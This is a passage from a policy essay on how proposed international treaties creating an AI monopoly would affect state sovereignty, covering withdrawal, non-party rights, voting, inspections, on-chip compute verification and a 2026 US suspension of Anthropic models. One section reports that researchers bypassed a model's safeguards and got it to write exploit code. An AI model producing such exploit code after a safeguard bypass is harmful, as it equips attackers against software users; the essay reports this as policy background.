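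Even so, a legal right to leave has some value. A clear exit clause settles whether a departing state is breaking the law, and that affects which sanctions others can justify. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under the treaty's withdrawal clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 2003, but many parties do not accept that it has left, and the US still accuses it of violating the treaty.

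The right to withdraw is worth much more to some members than to others. The US could credibly threaten to leave Intelsat for AGI, because it would host half the computing power and the companies that build the models. That threat would give it influence over decisions that never come to a vote. A smaller founder would have the same legal right to leave, but it would lack control because nobody would expect it to build a frontier model alone.

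Finke also grades possible conditions for relaxing a cap by how well they preserve sovereignty. An exit for extraordinary events scores high, while creating a single global AI project scores low, partly because the project could become powerful compared with any one signatory. These grades are one researcher's qualitative judgements, based on a definition of sovereignty as complete autonomy in internal and external affairs. They therefore show that a monopoly threatens autonomy, which few people dispute, but are little help in judging whether states would stay legally independent.

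### States that never agreed

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Consent to an obligation must be express and in writing, but consent to a right is presumed.

Good standing in Intelsat for AGI fits these rules rather well. India, as a non-member, would have no legal duty to keep its training runs below 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would have an offer of equity and trade if it did. Article 36 allows treaties to attach such conditions to the rights they give outsiders. India's position would still be weak, because under Article 37 the members could change or withdraw those rights without its consent, unless they had meant the rights to be irrevocable.

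A state that stays outside the treaty might also lose some of its freedom over time. Article 38 does not prevent a treaty rule from becoming customary international law, which binds states whether or not they signed the treaty. If nearly every government came to treat large unlicensed training runs as illegal, India might have to object openly and often to keep its right to conduct them.

Cutting a state out of AI trade does not by itself impose an obligation on it. Governments may generally refuse to sell chips to another state unless they have promised otherwise. The new treaty would not cancel a promise that members had made to a non-member such as India in an earlier trade agreement. To justify breaking off sales, members would have to rely on exceptions in that agreement, such as the national security exceptions found in many trade agreements.

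Whether a trade ban could force a state to join is a harder question. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in the text published by AALCO, an organisation through which Asian and African governments consult on international law, a treaty is void if it was procured by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. The article does not mention economic pressure. At the conference that drafted the convention, nineteen states, most of them from Asia, Africa and Latin America, proposed adding it. Western governments feared this would put too many treaties in doubt, and the conference settled on a separate statement.

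That statement, the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, condemns such pressure and reaffirms the sovereign equality of states, but it does not void any treaty. If India joined a monopoly only because it could no longer buy chips, its signature would be valid. Krasner would probably still call the deal coerced, because India can buy advanced chips today and the founders would have removed that option before asking it to join. The legal test and Krasner's give different answers mainly because the legal test requires force.

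MIRI's draft comes closer to binding states that have not joined. In its first article, each party promises to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to "dissuade and prevent" the development of superintelligence in those states. Read narrowly, this clause respects Article 34 because it binds only the parties. But that draft article also gives only parties the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Non-parties never accepted that rule, so it cannot legally bind them.

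The draft allows attacks, including on non-parties, as a last resort, normally after steps such as an appeal to the Security Council. The attacks must be necessary and proportionate, and the draft forbids annexation and regime change. Parties agree not to regard such attacks as aggression, but they cannot waive the rights of non-parties. The UN Charter allows force with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require acting first. Some lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but even that view would have to be broadened considerably to cover a training run that might one day produce a dangerous system.

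Authorisation from the Security Council would solve the legal problem. Every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the council's decisions, so an outsider could not complain that it had never consented. But the US and China could not obtain that authorisation alone, because Britain, France and Russia also have vetoes.

The threat of force could undermine the treaty. Under the draft, a state that stays out has no attack to fear if it trains nothing large. But the presumption about unauthorised development covers any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that wanted to train a model of that size for its hospitals might join only because members can apply for exemptions. If the threat behind that choice was unlawful, the government could argue under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that its consent was void.

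### Unequal votes

Sovereign equality mainly means that each state has the same legal standing, can make treaties, and need not obey any other state unless it has agreed to. States can be equal in this sense and still have unequal power in some institutions. The UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", but gives five of them a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council.

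The International Monetary Fund (IMF) departs further from one vote per state. Each member has the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5 per cent of the total, plus additional votes in proportion to its financial quota. The most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them alone. The other members are still regarded as legally independent.

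Like the IMF, Intelsat for AGI would tie votes to money. The US can lose a vote at the IMF, but its majority in Intelsat for AGI would let it outvote all the other members combined on any ordinary matter. This looks more like delegation to one government than pooling, in which states decide jointly and any of them may be outvoted.

The founders' condition for major decisions would restore some equality, because each founder counts once. Amending the IMF's constitution similarly requires the support of three-fifths of the members as well as 85 per cent of the votes. The choice between the two versions of Forethought's text therefore affects equality as well as influence.

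MIRI's draft is unequal in another way, because the US and China would hold the only two seats on its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues write that the council emulates the NPT's Board of Governors, but that board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency and has 35 members. If a smaller party complained that the US had misused force against it, the complaint would go to the council, where the US could veto any finding against itself. The parties' duties would be more equal than those in the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars the others from acquiring them, because the US and China would be under the same training ban as everyone else.

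Unequal terms do not make a treaty invalid, because states may agree to them. All states keep an equal right to refuse the terms at the start, but those with worse alternatives to signing are less able to use that right.

### Sovereignty as good standing

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that, for nearly every country, sovereignty now consists in "membership in reasonably good standing" in international regimes rather than in freedom to act alone. These regimes are the shared rules and institutions that govern matters such as trade, aviation and arms. A government outside them takes orders from nobody, but it also has little influence and poor prospects for growth.

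On their view, joining an AI monopoly could increase a state's sovereignty, and a state refused good standing would lose some of it even if it kept all its diplomatic relations. This seems to me to explain why sovereignty is valuable better than it explains what sovereignty is. India never signed the NPT, and after it tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier states set up a group to restrict nuclear exports. The group exempted India from its main restrictions only in 2008. The restrictions did India serious harm in those decades, but it remained a recognised state that could make treaties and sit in the United Nations, and it eventually negotiated its return to nuclear trade.

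Exclusion from AI might harm a state much more than exclusion from nuclear technology. Nuclear suppliers withheld one technology, while a country that lost its standing under Forethought's treaty would lose all AI-related trade. If AI comes to do most kinds of economically useful work, that loss would affect medicine, finance and manufacturing at once, and the excluded state could not easily make up for it through good standing in other regimes.

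The Chayeses were also sceptical of sanctions. They thought states break treaties mostly because the rules are unclear or because they lack the capacity to comply, and that help and persuasion work better than punishment. Forethought's test requires a country to have "verifiably" stayed within the limit. A poor government with few inspectors could fail that test without training anything. On the Chayeses' reasoning, the organisation should offer such a government technical help before taking away its standing.

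### The United States, the Netherlands and India

The United States would remain legally independent under either of the more detailed treaties. Intelsat for AGI would place it above the other members and let it leave with most of what it needs to continue alone. MIRI's draft would make China its only equal. To withdraw from that treaty, the US would have to destroy its large chip clusters or put them under the control of a council on which China has a veto. A future US government may be less likely to keep this promise than any other in the draft.

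The Netherlands would still be recognized as a state, as it is inside the European Union, but its equality with other states would suffer more. The US could outvote it on ordinary matters under Intelsat for AGI, and two other governments could change its obligations under MIRI's draft treaty. If it left MIRI's treaty, it would lose the business that gives it influence, because the advanced lithography machines in ASML's factories would count as chip-making equipment that must leave the country or stop working.

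India would have no obligations under a treaty it had not signed. Under Intelsat for AGI, it would face heavy economic pressure, but present law permits that pressure and India would remain legally sovereign. Under MIRI's draft, India would still be a recognised state, but the parties would claim a right to attack its data centres under rules it had never accepted. Such an attack would violate India's rights as an independent and equal state unless the Security Council had authorised it or India had given real grounds for self-defence.

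## How much outside authority would operate inside a state?

A state can keep its legal independence while foreign officials make decisions on its territory. An AI monopoly would test Westphalian sovereignty, the exclusion of outside authority, more directly than it would test legal independence, because a ban on large training runs would have little effect unless someone could inspect data centres, companies and laboratories.

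A promise not to train large models would not by itself breach Westphalian sovereignty, but a treaty could do so by giving outsiders power over the people and institutions that have to keep the promise. Krasner's history of lending to weak governments shows how extensive such power can be. After 1897, a foreign commission chose which Greek revenues to control, including tobacco duties and the customs at Piraeus, and binding arbitration settled its disputes with Greek agencies. The Ottoman Empire's creditors had their own administration inside the empire, with more than eight thousand employees by 1912.

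A foreign inspector who is only allowed to look and report has some authority, because the host state cannot lawfully turn the inspector away. The inspector has much more authority if a company needs the inspector's signature before it can start work.

### What the treaties would bring inside

MIRI's draft is the only one of the three designs that spells out such powers article by article. Its main intrusions are these, with the shutdown switches of Forethought's Intelsat for AGI in the last row:

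| Intrusion | Who decides | Can the host refuse? | Who has the legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to train with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | An American and a Chinese inspector, each with a veto | No | The state, though the developer needs the signatures |
| Registering chips and moving them to declared sites | The technical body | No | The state, which must compel owners |
| Continuous checks on chip use | The technical body | No, though sensitive sites may get lighter checks | The state and, in practice, the operator |
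| Research bans | The technical body | No, though the US and China can veto changes | The state, which must punish researchers |
| Interviews and resident auditors | The technical body, with American and Chinese staff | It may oversee interviews | The state; the draft states no duty to answer |
| Whistleblowing | The person who reports | No | The state; employers cannot enforce secrecy |
| Challenge inspections | The US and China together | Only the US and China | The state |
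| Shutdown switches | Leaders of the founding states | Not once the switches are in place | Nobody; a switch acts on the machines |

Suppose a Dutch university wants to train a language model with 10²³ FLOP. The Dutch government has to report the run in advance and give the technical body supervised access to the training data and code. Two inspectors, one representing the American government and one the Chinese, then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Either inspector can demand changes or refuse approval, and the draft doesn't require them to give reasons. Once training starts, the technical body can ask for copies of the half-trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

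The Dutch government never makes the decision, so by Krasner's test this is a clear breach of Westphalian sovereignty. An American university would be in much the same position. Only one of its two inspectors would be foreign, but the US government could not overrule that inspector's refusal.

The rules on chips would cover even some single servers, although the limit is sixteen H100s. Under the draft, any cluster that exceeds that limit in either speed or memory has to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s perform 15,824 trillion operations a second and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. By Nvidia's published figures, one standard server with eight of its later B200 chips performs about 18,000 trillion and has 1,440 gigabytes. A hospital with one such server would have to declare it and open it to inspection, or move it. Smaller groups of chips can stay where they are, provided the owner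 does not network them together or rotate them between sites to escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues think the limit may have to fall to eight H100s.

Governments would update their registers of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved an AI chip. Owners could scrap broken chips only under supervision.

Finding the clusters would involve outsiders in police work. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. Governments would have to go through sales records, question technicians and investigate smuggling, while foreign inspectors accompanied their officers and checked the results. This too fits Krasner's description of a breach, because a state's personnel would work under outside supervision.

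Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared facilities. The technical body could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that operators had described them honestly. Some methods would reveal little about the work being done. For example, training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables and monitor the chips' work less closely. But if the technical body decided that its methods gave too little assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, even if it had done nothing wrong.

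### Researchers and informants

The research rules affect people who own no chips. They cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. The technical body's research division sorts this work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must stop. Governments may not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, or let others carry it out. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted.

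Each country sets its own penalties, but the division decides which research is unlawful. The head of the technical body can make temporary changes to that definition overnight, as with the training thresholds. The meaning of a national criminal law could therefore change without a vote in the national parliament.

In the United States, such a ban might not survive in court, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution's protection of speech. The nearest precedent is a law that treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produced it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law is constitutional.

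To check that the bans were working, the US and China would interview scientists who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones, and would place auditors inside some high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, which they think may be few enough to keep track of. The technical body could also monitor where these researchers work. As a precedent, they cite a centre established in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful employment, but it is a weak precedent for compulsory monitoring because those scientists took the work by choice.

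Employees, contractors and public officials could report hidden chips or secret training runs directly to the technical body. Their government could not prosecute or dismiss them for it, other parties would offer them asylum, and any contract requiring their silence would be void. European states have long let individuals complain to an outside body. By Krasner's account, the European Commission on Human Rights used to receive about 4,000 communications a year. But a report on a military data centre would contain state secrets, unlike most complaints about prison conditions.

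Countries differ on whether such clauses bind private parties directly. The draft addresses governments, and most of its duties would reach companies through national law. Dutch courts, however, directly apply treaty provisions that are clear enough to bind individuals, and rank them above conflicting Dutch statutes. A Dutch employee might therefore be able to rely on the clause that voids secrecy agreements without waiting for a national law. An American court would generally need an act of Congress before applying the clause, unless the treaty clearly took effect without one.

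### Switches

Forethought's shutdown switches, meant to deter a seizure of the project, would work without the host's cooperation. Leaders of other founding states could, for example, shut down a data centre in Texas without any American official or employee carrying out their order. The US could refuse to have the switches installed, but once they were in place it could resist only by tampering with them. The switches would affect only the project's own data centres, whereas MIRI's inspectors would work in every declared data centre.

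MIRI's draft lists remote deactivation among the possible ways of checking chip use. This would let the Executive Council disable chips when it could not verify compliance. The US and China would both have to agree to do this, so either could protect its own chips, but no other state could.

### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

States have let foreign inspectors live beside sensitive sites before. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. For up to thirteen years, each side could weigh large vehicles leaving the other's plant and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside the plant.

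Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work inside states. Non-nuclear-weapon members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) place their nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. Its staff measure the material, compare it with the operator's records, seal containers and watch them by camera. Scher and colleagues cite agency figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. A state can reject a particular inspector, and routine visits normally cover only agreed points in a plant.

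About 140 states have also brought into force an Additional Protocol, based on a model from 1997, which lets the agency look for undeclared material and activities. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site, and can take swabs to look for traces of uranium or plutonium. The state can limit what they see to protect safety, commercial secrets or information useful to bomb-makers, but it must still let them do enough to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden.

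These are wide powers of inspection, but no state needs an IAEA inspector's approval to start a reactor. If the agency finds a breach, its board can report the state to the Security Council. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after member states supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and the agency could not force entry. MIRI's training inspectors would have a power that the IAEA lacks, and they would answer to two governments instead of an international agency.

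The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows searches at shorter notice. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, whether or not the host has declared it. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours of the request. The host has no right to refuse, but it does not have to let the inspectors past the perimeter until 108 hours after they arrive in the country. It can also remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter.

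In the first twenty-five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member asked for a challenge inspection. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, and the accused can demand one in return. Governments also have milder options. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the convention's inspectorate to analyse samples rather than demanding to search a site in Russia. The thousands of routine inspections at declared chemical plants are therefore much better evidence of how much inspection states will tolerate.

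MIRI modelled its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but made several changes. The host would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from any party could inspect people leaving as well as vehicles, whereas the convention exempts people and their private cars. Each party could face up to twenty such inspections a year. The usual ways of protecting secrets would work badly, because logging off the computers in a data centre would hide most of what the inspectors had come to see.

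The most important change is that the US and China could each block a search of their own territory, while smaller states could not. The chemical convention presumes that an inspection will go ahead, whereas MIRI's draft requires both countries to agree to it. Scher and colleagues present challenge inspections as a critical check on cheating, but this rule would make the inspections least reliable against the two countries best able to cheat.

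American law suggests how a powerful state might limit inspections even without a veto. The act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention contains no such exception. The convention does allow for constitutional limits on searches, so American officials can seek a warrant when an owner refuses entry. MIRI's fifteen articles make no similar allowance, though negotiators could add one in the unwritten annexes.

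### On-chip monitoring as a substitute for inspectors

Many proposals would reduce the need for visits by building the checks into the chips. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes mechanisms that can confirm where a chip is, stop it from working without a valid licence (called offline licensing), or restrict its networking to keep it from joining a large cluster. More advanced mechanisms might detect what a chip is being used for and block forbidden uses.

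Belfield describes a check, proposed in 2023, that reveals much less. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, the aim is to confirm facts about an AI system without compromising its security or exposing proprietary information. This check comes close to that aim, though Belfield still expects that inspectors may have to visit to make sure nobody has tampered with the chips.

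Nobody can yet rely on such devices. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop ones that could withstand a competent government that feared getting caught. They think retrofitting existing chips might then take another one or two years. David (in Somerville) (2026), a non-specialist, also found the tools unready in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey on the forum LessWrong. If they are right, a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would be less intrusive than continuous monitoring, because inspectors can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than they can find out what it is computing. However, the host state would lose the use of its machines.

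A treaty that relied on on-chip devices would still need inspectors with the power to search for hidden chips, because chips without the devices would go unmonitored. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies report how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland points out that this scheme has the same gap, since a company could cheat by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors.

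More monitoring can also expose more than the treaty needs. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who observe that the transparency needed to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies this to a US-China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Better analysis of the monitoring data would catch more violations but also let each side infer more about the other's unrelated secrets.

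Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the treaty would still have to specify who controls it. A chip that only reports its use could replace some inspection visits and leave the host's authority much as it was. Under offline licensing, a foreign body that issued the licences could stop a data centre by not renewing them. That body would have more authority than any IAEA inspector, without sending anyone into the country. On-chip verification therefore reduces physical intrusion but may not reduce intrusion on Westphalian sovereignty. A government that wanted to protect that sovereignty could insist on chips that report their use but that no outsider can disable.

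### Audits in place of an inspectorate

Some designs rely less on a central inspectorate. In November 2026 the law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly published a two-part argument on the legal website Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint in frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

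If Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives, a treaty between the two countries would be a contract in Krasner's sense, since neither would be worse off. The treaty could still let in outside authority, depending on who did the auditing. An American auditor can check an American company's reports without any foreign official entering the country, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust the result. An audit that satisfies a rival needs evidence the host does not control, and getting it usually requires giving outsiders some access.

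*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a compromise between national and foreign auditors. Above a training threshold, developers would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Each state would keep the authority to pause development if its own institute gave the order, but if the network could overrule that institute, it would have much the same power over a training run as MIRI's technical body has.

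### Many data centres or almost none

The United States has more AI computing power than any other country, so it would probably host the most inspectors under MIRI's draft. Its companies would have the most chips to register and the most trade secrets at risk. In return, it would have a veto over the technical body, over challenge inspections and over the appointment of the body's head. The United States would lose autonomy mainly to China, whose inspectors could stop medium-sized training runs in the United States.

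A country such as Malawi might have no cluster above the limit, so it would have no resident inspectors and no training runs that needed approval. It would still have to set up an agency to police research, pass laws with penalties, protect whistleblowers and open any suspected site within a day, and it would have no veto. If one of its universities later bought a large server, the technical body would have to approve the delivery, and foreign officials could monitor the server's use from the first day. Malawi would therefore give outsiders more formal authority than the US would, but that authority would affect it less until it began to build an AI industry.

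MIRI's draft restricts research that improves the manufacture of AI chips, so much of the burden on the Netherlands would fall outside its data centres. The technical body could tell ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, which of its research projects were lawful, and might place American and Chinese auditors in the company's laboratories.

India could avoid these articles by staying out of MIRI's treaty, but it would still face the threat of force behind them. Under Intelsat for AGI, it would still have to show that it obeyed the training ban to keep its good standing. Forethought does not say who would check this or what access they would need. Like any non-member, India could turn the inspectors away, but it would risk its good standing. It would also have no vote on who the inspectors were or what they could ask to see.

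## How much control over economies and borders would be lost?

Governments also want to collect taxes, build up industries and stop harmful things at the border. These aims belong to domestic and interdependence sovereignty, and they depend on a government's ability to get results as well as its right to decide. A monopoly can only take away control that a state already has, and most states have very little control over frontier AI.

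Most states would lose little control over their economies, because they own few of the world's AI chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. These counts include only clusters that Epoch AI could find, so the proportions are more useful than the totals.

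The imbalance matters more for training AI than for using it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, while each country can pay for its own copies. Abecassis and colleagues start from Grok 4's training cost of $480 million and project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, using a cluster of chips worth about $20 billion. Few governments could pay for that alone every year.

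A country in this position can buy American or Chinese AI and become dependent on the seller, who might copy its data, raise the price or end the service. Or it can use less AI and fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues call these options "dependency" and "weakness". They had a reason to stress the dangers of both, because they were arguing for a joint project of mid-sized countries, but seven months later the US government did cut off a service its allies were using.

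### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later, the company received a letter from the US Department of Commerce. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

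The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model found several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives two accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* records two other explanations for the order that were circulating at the time: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, and that the order was part of a continuing dispute between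 the company and the administration.

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it relied on export rules under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can impose those rules on a single company immediately by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely is an export at all, since the weights never leave the company's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

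The order applied to many people whom the United States normally treats as allies. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in software. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists cyber defenders from partner countries among those barred. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had all been studying or testing the model. The order allowed American citizens to use both models, but they lost access as well.

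Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for a British exemption and reportedly heard that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The G7 leaders met at Evian in France the following week. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes talks on a scheme that would exempt a limited number of partners from the ban. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for "broad and inclusive" access. Emmanuel Macron, quoted in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), warned that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. His prime minister had announced the day before that France would adopt an AI model based on technology from the French company Mistral. Mark Carney of Canada was milder, saying that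 nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify".

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some of them, and *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a LessWrong post, puts the number at more than a hundred. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

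The controls lasted less than three weeks, but American officials have continued to influence later releases. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this licensing in all but name, although the president's executive order of 2 June says it creates no such requirement. By October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments as one of the unknowns. This doubt has practical effects. In September, Britain's AI Security Institute had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before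 its release, and the EU's cybersecurity agency still could not use the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

No foreign government lost a legal right in June. Britain could still tax, regulate or ban AI on 13 June, as it could on 11 June. But it had lost a supply of AI that it had never controlled and could not restore through its own laws. The United States was exercising interdependence sovereignty, meaning control over what leaves its territory. It did so clumsily, because it could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off its own citizens.

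Most users could also switch to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes Alex Stamos, a security executive, on companies rushing to sign backup contracts with suppliers outside the US. American business wanted the ban to end too. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on customers around the world adopting their best models. A monopoly would remove the rival suppliers and probably most of the commercial pressure to end a ban.

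### Who would decide instead

Of the three designs, only Forethought's Intelsat for AGI says much about how the world would use the monopoly's models. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC, the models would stay in a facility cut off from outside networks, so for some time no economy could run on them. MIRI's draft would allow no new frontier models to distribute. The comparison with the present is therefore clearest for Forethought's version:

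| Decision | Now | Under Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| How a model must behave | The developer, within the law where it sells | Members, by a major decision |
| When to release a model | The developer, though Washington can delay it | Members, by a major decision |
| Whether to publish the weights | The developer | Members, by a major decision |
| Whether to cut off a country | The developer or its government | Members, by a major decision on good standing |
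| What to charge | Competing developers | Members, by an ordinary majority, so the US alone |
| Who receives the profits | The developer's shareholders | Holders of equity, including states in good standing |

The first row concerns the "model spec", a document that sets out how a model should behave, what it should refuse and whose instructions come first. Companies write these documents now. Forethought would have the members set limits on them, for example that a model must not be loyal to any one country or person. That would be a gain for the Netherlands, whose government currently has no say in what Anthropic or OpenAI writes beyond what European law requires.

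But everyone would then have the same frontier model. South Koreans who disliked GPT-4's answer about the Dokdo islands could look for another model or build one. As a founder of Intelsat for AGI, South Korea would have one voice among nine on the rules of the only frontier model, and any model it built would have to stay below the training threshold. European law would also lose some force. A company that wants European customers has to accept European rules because a competitor will serve them if it refuses, but a sole supplier could refuse and wait. Forethought says other countries could threaten the US with closing their markets to AI, but that threat works best before the monopoly exists.

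The United States would give up more of this control than any other country. At present it can stop the use of an American model by letter and allow it again the same way. With 52% of the votes it could still block any release, but under the founders' condition it would need the support of at least five other founding governments to approve one. An American hospital might wait for a new model because Canada, Japan and two or three others had doubts.

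Foreign users would be better protected against a repeat of June, at least on paper, because cutting off a whole country would require a major decision to remove its good standing. Abecassis and colleagues argue that blanket refusals are harder to sustain when the states controlling a model have different interests, whereas a single state has few internal reasons to hold back. In June, for example, Canada would presumably have objected on Britain's behalf.

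Forethought's text leaves two ways around this protection, though negotiators could close each with one added sentence. The list of major decisions includes "when to deploy a model" but does not mention withdrawing one that people are already using. If a withdrawal is not a deployment decision, it needs only an ordinary majority, and the US could order one alone. The text also omits the immunity from host countries' laws that treaties usually grant to the international bodies they found. An American company under contract to build the models would still have to obey a letter from the Department of Commerce. Half the data centres would be abroad and could in principle keep serving customers, but only if six founders had already agreed to decrypt the weights there.

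Even with those repairs, the monopoly could make a cutoff less likely and still increase the expected loss, because a state that was cut off could not buy a frontier model from anyone else. If a cutoff became half as likely but four times as damaging, the expected loss would double.

### Prices, profits and taxes

Forethought's summary promises countries in good standing "cheap restricted API access", meaning they could send requests to the models over a network at a low price. The treaty text in the appendix promises only that they can buy access, not that it will be cheap, and it does not class setting prices as a major decision.

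For a country that buys its AI from abroad, the price affects tax revenue as well as business costs. Suppose a Dutch insurer spends €80,000 a year on an employee, and a third of that goes to the state in taxes and social contributions. If the insurer replaces the employee with a foreign AI service costing €20,000 a year, the state loses about €27,000. The insurer's profit rises by €60,000, on which it pays about €15,000 in tax at the Dutch corporate rate of 25.8%. The state is roughly €11,000 a year worse off until the employee finds other work.

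All of that could happen without a treaty. If a monopoly charged €60,000 for the same service, the insurer would still switch, but its extra profit would be only €20,000 and the tax on it about €5,000. The treasury's loss would nearly double. The additional €40,000 would go to the organisation, and even if all of it were profit, a Dutch stake of just under 2% would return less than €800 to the Netherlands.

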